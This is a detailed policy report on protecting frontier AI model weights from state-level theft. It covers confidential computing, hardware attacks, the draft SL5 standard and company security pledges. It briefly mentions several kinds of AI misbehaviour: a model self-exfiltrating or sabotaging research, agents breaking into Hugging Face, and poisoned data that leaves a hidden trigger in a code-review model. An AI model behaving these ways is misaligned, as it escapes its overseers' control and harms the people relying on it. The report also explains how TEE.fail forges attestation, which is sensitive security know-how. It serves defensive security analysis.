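Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing range from about 1 percent to 40 percent. Most of the difference comes from the software, because the GPU itself calculates almost as fast with the protection on. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, ran the multiplications that make up most of a model's work at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delays come from moving data and commands between the processor and the GPU, because all of it must be encrypted or signed.

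Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to a B200, another Blackwell chip, took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. Their test program sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and a step took 6.4 milliseconds with the protection on instead of 2.6. When they bundled all the commands into one package, the protection added only 4 percent to the time. Similarly, Yin and Wang found that a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the standard program and 8.4 seconds with one written for protected hardware.

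Results are less favourable on an older chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that two open models took 21 to 30 percent longer to answer with confidential computing.

| Chip | What the test measured | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Waiting time for answers | 21 to 30% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
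| B300 | Amount of text served | 13 to 27% | Yin and Wang |
| B200, standard software | Amount of text served | 30 to 40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, well configured | Amount of text served | 1 to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The lowest figures come from people with an interest in them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes software for confidential computing. Most of Yin and Wang's results also come from single runs. But both papers report large slowdowns with standard settings, which a company promoting its product would probably leave out, and explain in detail what takes the extra time.

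The configuration greatly affects the cost. If a company spends $1 billion a year on serving customers, making up for a 2 percent slowdown costs about $20 million. Making up for a 25 percent slowdown takes a third more hardware, or about $333 million. A leading AI company has the engineers to get close to the lower figure, so cost is no longer a strong reason to leave served models unprotected.

The slowdown from protecting the largest models is less certain. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1.5 percent when they spread a 229-billion-parameter model over four GPUs. With eight, it rose to about 3 percent because more GPUs exchange more encrypted data. They tested only one machine. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs in many machines, so the 10 to 13 percent slowdown measured on eight GPUs may not hold at that scale.

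### Breaking the protection with cheap hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the Intel and AMD processors that confidential computing relies on. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. The board lets the attacker watch or alter the data passing between them.

| Attack | Equipment | What it broke |
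|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than 50 euros | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory |
| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | Attestation for SGX, an Intel technology that protects single programs, also with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Attestation on newer Intel servers with DDR5 memory, and secret keys on AMD's |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. WireTap uses readily available second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The group that made WireTap then extended it to newer machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of their setup at less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup.

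TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker who watches the encrypted data for long enough can recognise repetitions and work out what some of them mean. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

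*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attacker needs both a few minutes alone with the server and a compromised operating system kernel. The second requirement is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because confidential computing is supposed to work even when an attacker controls the operating system.

Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's status check rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports claiming that any computer was protected. They could also present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. This let them run AI programs without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

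The researchers demonstrated this on publicly available software, including Phala's, and did not attack an AI company or report reading a GPU's memory. But an AI company's key server relies on these same reports. If it accepted a forged one, it would send the key to the weights to a machine the thief controls. A thief might not need to forge a report. In another test, the researchers extracted one computer's private key for a blockchain project called Secret directly from protected memory, then used it to obtain the project's master key. A key to model weights would pass through the same kind of memory.

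### The manufacturers' reply

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021. It advised customers to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said its position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

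This is a reasonable answer for most customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider mainly has to worry about remote hackers and other customers, because the provider has guards, cameras and locked rooms. The manufacturers had also described the limits of their products before anyone published these attacks. Intel offers a partial defence against Battering RAM on some newer processors. But the weakness is in the hardware, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

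The answer is much less useful to a company that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack. Technicians routinely open servers to replace faulty parts, and an intelligence service can recruit a technician or get its own agent hired as one. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance, of the kind Edward Snowden revealed, as possible routes for the Battering RAM attack.

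A state may also be able to tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. RAND's experts rated this kind of supply chain attack very likely to succeed. The tampering could in principle happen inside a chip. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a manufacturer could secretly alter a small wireless device to leak a model's weights in its Wi-Fi signals. The prototype did not contain an AI chip, and data centre hardware is far more complex, so it demonstrates only the principle.

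The problem is worst when the attacker owns the building where the model runs. Gekker and colleagues see confidential computing as a way for AI companies to run their models on customers' servers, or on other hardware they don't control, without giving away the weights. If the owner of that hardware is a foreign government, or has to obey one, the owner's engineers can open the machines whenever they like. The company would then be relying on the hardware to resist physical tampering, which the manufacturer excludes from its security guarantees.

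A company can make these attacks harder by checking that a protected processor is in a known, secure data centre, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. Some services have begun to do this since the disclosure of TEE.fail. An approved list would stop a thief who buys a server, extracts its key at home and impersonates a protected machine, but not an agent who attacks a server already on the list.

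The agent would still have to take the server out of service and fit the interposer without anyone asking why, and he would need help from somebody who can compromise the server's software. Unless he could copy the encrypted weights from the same machine, he would have to get them elsewhere. A strict limit on outbound data would slow any transfer of the weights over the network, but somebody who can get an interposer into the building may be able to carry a disk out. Confidential computing therefore adds to the protection that a well-guarded building provides but can't replace it.

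### What Nvidia's newest chips still lack

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues identifies several gaps between what Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide and what a company would need to defend against the strongest states. One is that Blackwell depends on the processor's trusted execution environment to isolate the GPU's memory and check the code it runs, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection may also defeat the GPU's. TEE.fail, published before the draft, shows that this is a practical concern. The draft calls for the AI chip to control access to its own memory, whatever the rest of the server does.

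Nvidia's threat model, like those of Intel and AMD, also excludes physical attacks, but the draft asks for tamper protection around the parts of a chip where data is readable during computation. Blackwell improves on the H100 by encrypting the links between GPUs, but it is less clear whether it also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that it does, though no cloud provider offered a suitable chip for testing at the time. Yin and Wang say the memory has only a firewall, but they rely on the study of the older H100. Memory encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who can open the chip's package and probe inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

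A third gap is that an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations to do something forbidden, even without touching the hardware. For example, a chip may need one operation that copies data within its memory and another that sends out finished answers. Both are harmless when the model's own program uses them, but a hostile program could use the first to copy some of the weights into the part of memory that holds answers, and the second to send them out. According to the draft, current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

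Thiergart and colleagues consider two possible remedies promising:

- A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC leaves the processor out of the trusted part of the system and has the AI chip's internal software verify the sequence of tasks as well as each task.
- An AI company could restrict its chips to a few large programs, after checking that neither a single program nor any combination of them can leak the weights. It could do this without waiting for the manufacturer, but its engineers would have to rewrite and recheck the programs whenever the model's design changed.

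Yin and Wang found another weakness on the B300. A customer who rents several linked GPUs can use attestation to check the GPUs, but not the software that controls the network between them or the routes that software has set up. Customers might assume attestation covers more than this. The data sent between the GPUs is encrypted, which limits the damage.

New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so the draft advises AI companies to press manufacturers for them while the next chips are still being designed. A company that asks only after a theft would spend those years using hardware it knew to be inadequate.

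### Hardware built only to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing that uses them. Banks already protect their secret keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. A bank's computer can use the device to sign a payment, but no command outputs the key. A secure weight module would likewise accept requests and return answers, with no command for reading the weights.

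An ordinary AI server depends on dozens of components, including an operating system, a hypervisor and drivers, and a flaw in any of them might expose the weights. The proposed device would have none of these and could perform only the operations needed to run a model. It would keep the weights in one part of its memory and the requests and answers in another, and its fixed connections would not carry weights from the first part to the second. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything other than run the model. Because the device would be much simpler than a GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work.

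Making a weight module resist physical attack is harder. A bank's module contains a fairly simple chip, whereas a weight module would need the computing power of a full GPU, with the heat and wiring that involves. Existing tamper-resistance standards were not written to address attacks by the strongest states. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against them would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The proposed target is a slowdown of less than 10 percent.

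The experts who helped write the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance and ordinary confidential computing fourth. That order seems right, because a company can buy confidential computing now and use it against the many attackers who never get near a server. The module is meant to stop the few who do, and it might also help countries verify an agreement about AI.

Even with a perfect module, customers could still train a copy of the model on its answers, and Gekker and colleagues say the module would achieve its full value only if this were limited. The module would also protect only the copies that serve users, because researchers need much freer access to the weights while they train and study a model. Finally, a company would hesitate to order thousands of chips that can perform only the operations of today's models, since they may be useless for next year's.

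### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Cryptographers have two ways to compute on data without decrypting it, so that no single machine ever holds it in readable form. Both work, but they are far too slow to run a frontier model.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. In a toy version, the owner hides 3 and 5 by adding the secret numbers 100 and 200, then sends out 103 and 205. The computer adds them to get 308, and the owner subtracts 300 to get 8. Real schemes can also multiply, and they hide the numbers far better, but each encrypted number takes up much more space than the original. Every operation adds a little random error, which the computer has to clear away with a slow extra step. The whole calculation is typically thousands of times slower, and often worse. If a model normally produces a token in 20 milliseconds,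 a slowdown of 10,000 times would stretch that to 200 seconds, and an answer of 500 tokens would take about 28 hours. Most work that applies homomorphic encryption to language models hides the customer's request from the company but leaves the company's weights unencrypted. Encrypting the weights as well makes the calculation slower still.

Secure multiparty computation divides the secret between several computers, none of which can read it alone. To hide a weight of 7, the owner might give one computer 52 and another minus 45, which add up to 7. The computers can add such numbers separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and running a language model consists mostly of multiplication. The exchanges take far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer needs ten rounds of messages, and each round takes 50 milliseconds because the computers are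 in different countries. The messages alone would then take 50 seconds per token. Putting the computers in one building speeds up the messages but makes it easier for one spy to gain control of all of them and reassemble the weights.

Researchers have made both methods much faster and have used them to run small language models. A frontier model is far larger and serves millions of people, so a company could accept a slowdown of only a few percent, or perhaps a few-fold for its most sensitive work. Both methods may be useful much sooner for protecting small secrets. For example, a company could divide the key to the weights between several sites, so that a thief would have to break into more than one.

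| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | Stored or transmitted weights, from anyone without the key | Very low | In general use |
| Confidential computing | Weights in use, from the machine's other software and its remote administrators | 1 to 3% when well configured, up to 40% otherwise; 10 to 13% for training on one machine | On sale now, but fails against some physical attacks |
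| Secure weight module | Weights in use, even from somebody holding the device | Target of less than 10% | A proposal, several years from production |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually customers' requests, from the company running the model; weights too, at extra cost | Thousands of times slower or worse | Small models only |
| Secure multiparty computation | Weights and requests, from each participating computer unless they collude | Far slower, with very heavy network traffic | Small models only |

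## The draft standard for resisting the strongest states

No chip on sale reliably keeps a model secret from somebody who can open the server, so a company that fears the strongest states has to guard its buildings, network and staff as well as its chips. In March 2026 a group called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for this. The draft would cut a company's most sensitive AI research off from the internet and keep its most valuable models in a further enclosure that lets data out only slowly.

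The design would make theft much harder, but it is untested. It also does not settle how to vet staff without a government's help or how to train one model in several places. Specialists disagree about whether any defence could hold off a top-priority operation for even two years. Past leaks from American nuclear and intelligence programmes partly support the sceptics, though those leaks happened mostly because the programmes did not follow strict rules.

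### Who wrote the draft, and what it is for

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner started the task force in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that Reiner runs. It had about 40 members that May, when Thiergart described it in a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). By the time Thiergart and colleagues published the draft, 100 people were working on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

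The draft's acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, who heads security at OpenAI; Vijay Bolina, who formerly headed security at Google DeepMind; and Robert Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA). According to a note, the people listed do not necessarily endorse the contents. Their help suggests that the companies take the problem seriously, but it does not commit any of them to adopting the standard.

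The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, the billion-dollar operation at the top of RAND's scale. It is written for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, which OpenAI expects to do by 2028. Such a company might earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it, so the standard covers only models used internally. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5. The draft avoids this question by allowing no public systems on the protected network.

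The goal is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as constructing buildings, getting security features into new chips and setting up a vetting programme. Companies can then put off the full cost until they need the protection. But a spy could copy a model before the switch was complete, and the new defences would protect only later models. A company would also have to avoid bringing an intruder's hidden software into the new network along with its own.

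SL5 may also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives an activation time of three to six months, but says that on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

The draft is a set of additions to a catalogue of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many organisations with strict security already use. The June edition by Thiergart and colleagues has 43 of these measures in ten groups. According to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 Task Force updated the text on 4 June but kept the version number 0.1. The task force's *Open Questions* lists the same unsolved problems as it did in March.

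### A researcher's path through the defences

A researcher testing a new way to train the company's best model can work in a city office, but the office must meet much the same standard as the rooms where American intelligence agencies read secret documents. It has soundproof walls, shielding that stops radio signals from getting out, and normally no windows. She leaves her phone outside and enters through a small chamber whose two doors never open at the same time, so nobody can slip in behind her. If an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

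At least two authorised people must be in these rooms at all times, and anyone without the highest of the draft's five staff clearance levels needs a constant escort. The draft describes that level as one for custodians of model weights, but it also requires every terminal on the protected network to be in such a room. Taken literally, this means every researcher on the network needs either a custodian's clearance or a permanent escort. Clearing everyone would weaken security, because even small doubts about each person add up.

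The researcher writes her program on an air-gapped network, so she can't look up an error message online or download a package. Files from outside first go to a separate staging area, where software screens them for malicious content and people review what it flags. She can quickly test her program on the air-gapped network using less sensitive models. AI agents can also run experiments on this network, inside closed environments with few privileges.

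The draft puts the best model in a "weight enclave", a smaller network inside the first with its own air gap and controlled connections to the rest. The enclave runs only code that the company has tested, approved and signed, so researchers can't type commands there and see what happens. This seriously restricts people who study how a model works internally, since they often choose the next measurement after seeing the last.

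Inside the enclave, the chips check a program's signature before running it, and decrypt the weights only in their own protected memory. The racks have 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of any escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion. Two people, one of them a custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

Her results leave through hardware that caps the outbound flow of data, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. The draft gives no value for the cap because the value depends on the model's size. To stay under the cap, the company can discard a model's written reasoning and send out only the answer. If the model writes 49 pages of reasoning for each page of answer, this cuts the traffic by 98 percent. The best model could also write a short plan for an experiment and leave the programming to a weaker model outside the enclave.

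If a researcher wants to share results with colleagues in another city, the data passes in sequence through two encryption devices from different makers. If each device has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices fail is one in 400. The chance would be higher if the attacker had tampered with both makers' products or if the makers used some of the same parts or software, which can be difficult to avoid.

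Anything too large for the network cap, such as a copy of the model, has to travel on encrypted disks. The disks bypass the cap, so their security depends on the encryption, the custodians and the guards.

### Training one model at several sites

AI companies increasingly want to spread the training of a single model over several data centres, partly because one place may not have enough electricity. The draft's rules may make this impossible.

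During training, each group of chips works through different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's weights. The groups then have to combine their gradients, or they would end up training different models. A full gradient has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. If a company sets its cap so that copying the model out would take a year, sending one full gradient would also take about a year. A cap high enough for ordinary training would let a thief copy the model in seconds or minutes.

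Disks can move data much faster than a connection with such a strict cap, but they still take hours to deliver. If each training step takes 10 seconds, an ordinary 90-day run combines corrections nearly 780,000 times, whereas a daily courier would allow only 90 exchanges. Some newer methods combine corrections only once every few hundred steps, but even one exchange every 500 steps would require about 17 deliveries a day.

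Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily disk deliveries could work for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The deliveries might suit this better than ordinary training because much of the computing time goes to generating attempts, which a slightly outdated copy of the model can do. But learning from old attempts tends to be less efficient, and nobody has shown that the method would produce a competitive frontier model.

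The alternative is to trust a fast encrypted link between the enclaves. The draft lists as an open question whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from the strongest states. Modern encryption is very hard to break by mathematics alone, so the danger comes mainly from faulty or sabotaged devices and stolen keys. A fast link would also remove the protection that works even when everything else fails, because an intruder who controlled one enclave and a device at the other end could send the whole model over the encrypted link.

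A company could avoid the conflict by building one enormous secure site, but it would have to choose a place with enough electricity years in advance. A company that has already spread its computers over several regions would have to rebuild much of its infrastructure or train smaller models.

### Staff and data that a company can't check

The draft's vetting programme imitates US government clearances. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the SF-86, the form used for those clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

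A private company can vet applicants using only legally available sources, so it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's friend works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. They also haven't settled how to apply equal standards to foreign citizens and offices abroad, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can watch its staff. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings and may be under pressure to pass a site on which the company has already spent heavily.

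Checking data is even harder. A spy could put poisoned examples into material the company will train on without entering its network. The model might then behave normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. If the company used that model to review code, the model could approve a program with a hidden flaw, and the company would then sign the program and run it beside the weights.

People can't read enough of the training data to keep poisoned data out. Someone who reads 20,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year gets through 40 million, so checking one token in 100,000 from a 15-trillion-token training set would take them nearly four years. Most screening therefore has to be automatic, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best detectors are not good enough against skilled attackers. The draft requires companies to isolate outside data and fund research into better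 detection. That may be all a standard can do at present, but a company that followed the draft completely could still let poisoned data in.

### Nevo's plan for a national effort

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, wants the American government to do much more of this work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a two- to three-year programme, run by the White House, to develop the technology and the secure sites. He thinks companies will underinvest if left alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

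The central part of the plan is a secure data centre, which the government would approach in stages.

| Stage | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, a government body) and the departments of Defense and Energy | They assess whether existing sites are suitable for conversion, and work out building requirements and legal powers |
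| Prototypes | Defense or Energy | Small sites run finished models but don't do the main training |
| Full-scale sites | Defense or Energy, with other agencies and companies | The government builds and owns the sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars |

The prototypes would also give a company somewhere to keep a model that turned out after training to be dangerous in the wrong hands. This would be useful because developers don't always know in advance what a model will be able to do. But the company would have trained the model on a weaker network, where a spy might already have copied it.

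Nevo does not break down the tens of billions or separate the cost of security from the cost of ordinary chips and power. Even at the low end, the sites would cost ten times as much as the largest operation on RAND's scale. They could still be worth the money, because the computers would also do useful work and a stolen model could cost the country far more than the thief spent.

The plan would also help companies without a government site. The defence research agency DARPA would develop tools to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that important programs do only what they should. Agencies would release some of their methods for making hardware resist tampering. Four times a year, teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, deception and physical break-ins, and the companies would have to fix the weaknesses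 those teams found.

Nevo and the task force agree that SL5 should be prepared before anyone has to use it, but they would put different people in charge. The task force starts with company networks and asks for government help where private measures fall short. Nevo would have the government own the most secure sites and let private partners help operate them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The task force's approach can start sooner. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force's team is already building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies. Nevo's approach is better suited to expensive measures that no single company has a commercial reason to pay for.

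### Whether a file in use can stay secret for two years

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has defined good enough security as an 80 to 90 percent chance that China would fail to steal a model's weights within two years, even if the theft were one of its three most important cyber operations of the year. He thinks RAND's SL5 roughly matches this standard.

The commenter jbash, who used to work in formal computer security, replied that nobody can reasonably expect to protect a file from such an attack for that long while it is in use. jbash thinks RAND's measures don't cover many standard spying techniques, and expects companies to refuse the isolation and the supply chain controls, then adopt weaker substitutes and call them equivalent.

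Even if Greenblatt's target is achievable, it leaves a lot of risk. If a state gave four companies top priority, and each had an independent 85 percent chance of holding out for two years, the chance that all four would hold out is about 52 percent. A state that wanted just one frontier model would therefore have about a 48 percent chance of getting it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. One is whether a company that followed every rule could stop such an attack, and the other is whether any company would follow every rule. The history of American secrets offers more evidence on the second question.

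### Los Alamos, the NSA and the CIA

The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, opened in 1943 on a remote plateau in New Mexico. It had fences, guards, badges and censored mail. By the end of 1944 Theodore Hall, a physicist there, was passing information to Soviet intelligence. In June 1945 another physicist there, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before its first test. The Soviet Union closely copied that design for its first bomb, tested in 1949.

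Security at Los Alamos failed by Greenblatt's two-year measure. Government vetting didn't prevent the leaks, since British security officials had cleared Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist. But Fuchs and Hall could carry the important ideas in their heads or on a few sheets of paper. Their success is strong evidence that algorithmic insights would leak from a similar laboratory, but much weaker evidence that a file of several terabytes would.

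More recent leaks show that insiders can also remove very large amounts of data. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home about 50 terabytes of digital material over some 20 years, according to prosecutors. That is about 25 times the size of a trillion-parameter model. The FBI arrested him in 2016, three years after Edward Snowden, another contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's documents.

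In the spring of 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole many of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing them. An internal inquiry estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not be more precise because the agency had kept too few records of activity on the network that held the tools. The inquiry concluded that if a foreign state had received the tools and not published them, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

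The inquiry also found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the CIA had no effective controls on removable disks. The SL5 draft would require approval by two people, signed code and close monitoring, any of which might have stopped Schulte. His case therefore does little to show that strict measures fail, but it is good evidence for jbash's other point, because even an agency whose job is keeping secrets had not applied strict measures to some of its most dangerous software.

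These cases don't show how likely a particular secret is to be kept, because secrets that are kept attract less attention. Thousands of people helped Britain read Germany's coded messages for most of the Second World War, and Germany never found out. But the Soviet Union did, through John Cairncross, a British official who worked with the codebreakers. On the other hand, none of the people who stole the American secrets is known to have had a billion-dollar operation behind him. Hall and Fuchs volunteered, and Snowden and Schulte apparently acted alone. A state that assigned its best people to recruit an insider should do better than one that waits for volunteers.

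Greenblatt's target looks possible for weights in a strict enclave, but there is no good evidence for a figure as high as 80 percent. Nevo's practice attacks could provide some evidence. If a defence stopped 14 independent attacks in a row, its owners could be about 95 percent confident that such attacks succeed less than a fifth of the time. At four attacks a year, this would take three and a half years, and the test teams would still be smaller than a real OC5 operation. jbash's pessimism is much easier to accept for ideas than for weights.

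### What the rules would cost in research time

The delay would depend on how often researchers need the best model. Suppose a programmer normally fixes a difficult fault in two days by trying 20 changes. If each change had to wait a working day for review and a signature, the same job would take four weeks. If she could find the fault on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, she might need only one signature, which would add a day.

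Thiergart thinks that the full methods of secret government programmes would ruin an AI company's productivity. In her talk, she said that American clearances take too long and that leading engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also called extreme compartmentalisation prohibitive. To limit these losses, the draft allows city offices and quick experiments outside the enclave. It includes no estimate of how much its rules would still slow research, which is the figure a company would need most when deciding whether to adopt it.

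Los Alamos had the same conflict. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss the whole problem. Those discussions probably helped them test a bomb a little over two years after the laboratory opened, but the discussions also gave spies a chance to learn about work outside their own jobs.

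These measures may become less of a burden as AI does more of the research. Working in a windowless building wouldn't affect AI agents, and agents inside the protected network could review code in minutes instead of a day. But the company would then rely on those agents to detect attacks, including attacks through their own training data. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat. It contains no measures specifically for this, although the cap and the signed code would also restrict such a model.

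### What government would bring

Unlike a company, a government can check applicants against intelligence files, warn companies about a planned operation, and threaten the state behind it. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security, better sharing of threat information second, and public-private partnerships sixth.

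Government contractors can also buy parts from Pentagon-approved chip suppliers and encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires. A change in the law could allow tougher screening for the most sensitive jobs. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

So far the government has mostly worked on guidance. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a CAISI framework for securing AI data centres. A few days later NIST released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft comparing the security of AI data centres with that of supercomputers. This work is useful, especially for companies that haven't reached SL3, but it falls far short of a programme costing tens of billions.

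Closer involvement would have drawbacks. If the government owned the building where a company's best model ran, officials could delay the company's work, demand access to the model or take it over. If few outsiders knew about the model, a president could use it for surveillance or to gain an advantage over political opponents. Foreign customers and governments would also have more reason to suspect that American agencies could read what they sent to the company's other models. The company and the government could reduce these risks by splitting the keys to the weights between them, so that neither could move or copy the model alone, and by letting a court or a congressional committee inspect the records.

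Officials and contractors would also add to the number of insiders. The test teams would learn the weaknesses of every leading AI company, so their reports would be among the most valuable documents a foreign spy could steal. The NSA has already lost material of this kind. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and criminals and foreign states soon used them in attacks around the world.

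Foreign staff would be hard to fit into a government system. Thiergart said a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens and that the companies can't replace them. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens. Applying that rule to AI research would exclude many of the people who build the models, and some might take their knowledge to a rival country. She favours a new, faster clearance process, open to anyone who is willing to work for the American side and can pass it.

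Whoever runs the vetting will also collect information that a spy could use for blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Many of the records came from the SF-86, the form that the draft uses as a model for its own. An AI company that collected similar forms from its researchers would have to protect them almost as carefully as the weights, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find researchers with debts, secrets or relatives within its reach.

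## Company promises and legal duties on security

No law requires an AI company to adopt the draft SL5 standard. The leading developers write their own security policies and can change them. Laws in the European Union and California require companies to describe their security practices and follow them, as will a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. These laws mostly let companies decide which attackers to defend against.

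AI companies' promises to defend against state-sponsored hackers are weak, and one has become weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic turned a commitment to stronger future security into a recommendation for the whole industry. When OpenAI released a model that it rated as critically dangerous for hacking, its published requirements covered misuse and the model's own behaviour but did not mention theft.

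### Why a company spends too little

A company that tightens its security pays the full cost and accepts the delay. If a foreign intelligence service steals its model, the company loses some of its lead, but much of the harm falls on other people, such as victims of cyberattacks the service carries out with the stolen model. If nobody discovers the theft, the company also avoids embarrassment.

Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $500 million security programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the programme would save the company $200 million, which is less than it costs, but would save the company and everyone else a combined $5.2 billion. These figures are invented, but a sensible manager could turn down such a programme whenever most of the harm would fall outside the company.

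Competition adds to the problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced new monitoring of its models that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Strict protection against thieves also uses computing power, as well as researchers' time, and a rival that skips it can spend both on its next model.

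Companies have their own reasons to protect their models. A competitor could use a stolen model to take their customers, and a public breach could cost them government contracts. These incentives lead companies to protect themselves fairly well against criminals and corporate spies, but are weakest for leading states, which are the most expensive attackers to stop and may never reveal what they took.

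### What five companies promise

Outsiders can judge a security promise only if they know which models it covers, which attackers the defences should stop, and what the company will do if those defences aren't ready. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

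| Company and date of policy | Trigger | Attacker to be stopped | If protection is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Most attackers, but not states that specifically target Anthropic | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations, and only for far more capable models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | No particular grade | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
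| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Set levels of ability, such as automating AI research | Recommends RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 | No fixed pause, and its measures may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe through hacking or chemical or biological weapons | Hackers in general | No release at high risk, no further development at critical risk |
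| xAI, August 2025 | No particular ability | "A motivated non-state actor" | No pause tied to security |

Google DeepMind's policy is the most specific because it refers to SL4, which RAND has spelled out. But Google recommends SL4 for the whole field and does not promise to reach it unilaterally. xAI clearly names an attacker, but its wording excludes all states. At the critical risk level, Meta promised security only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could use "commercially practicable" to avoid almost any expensive measure.

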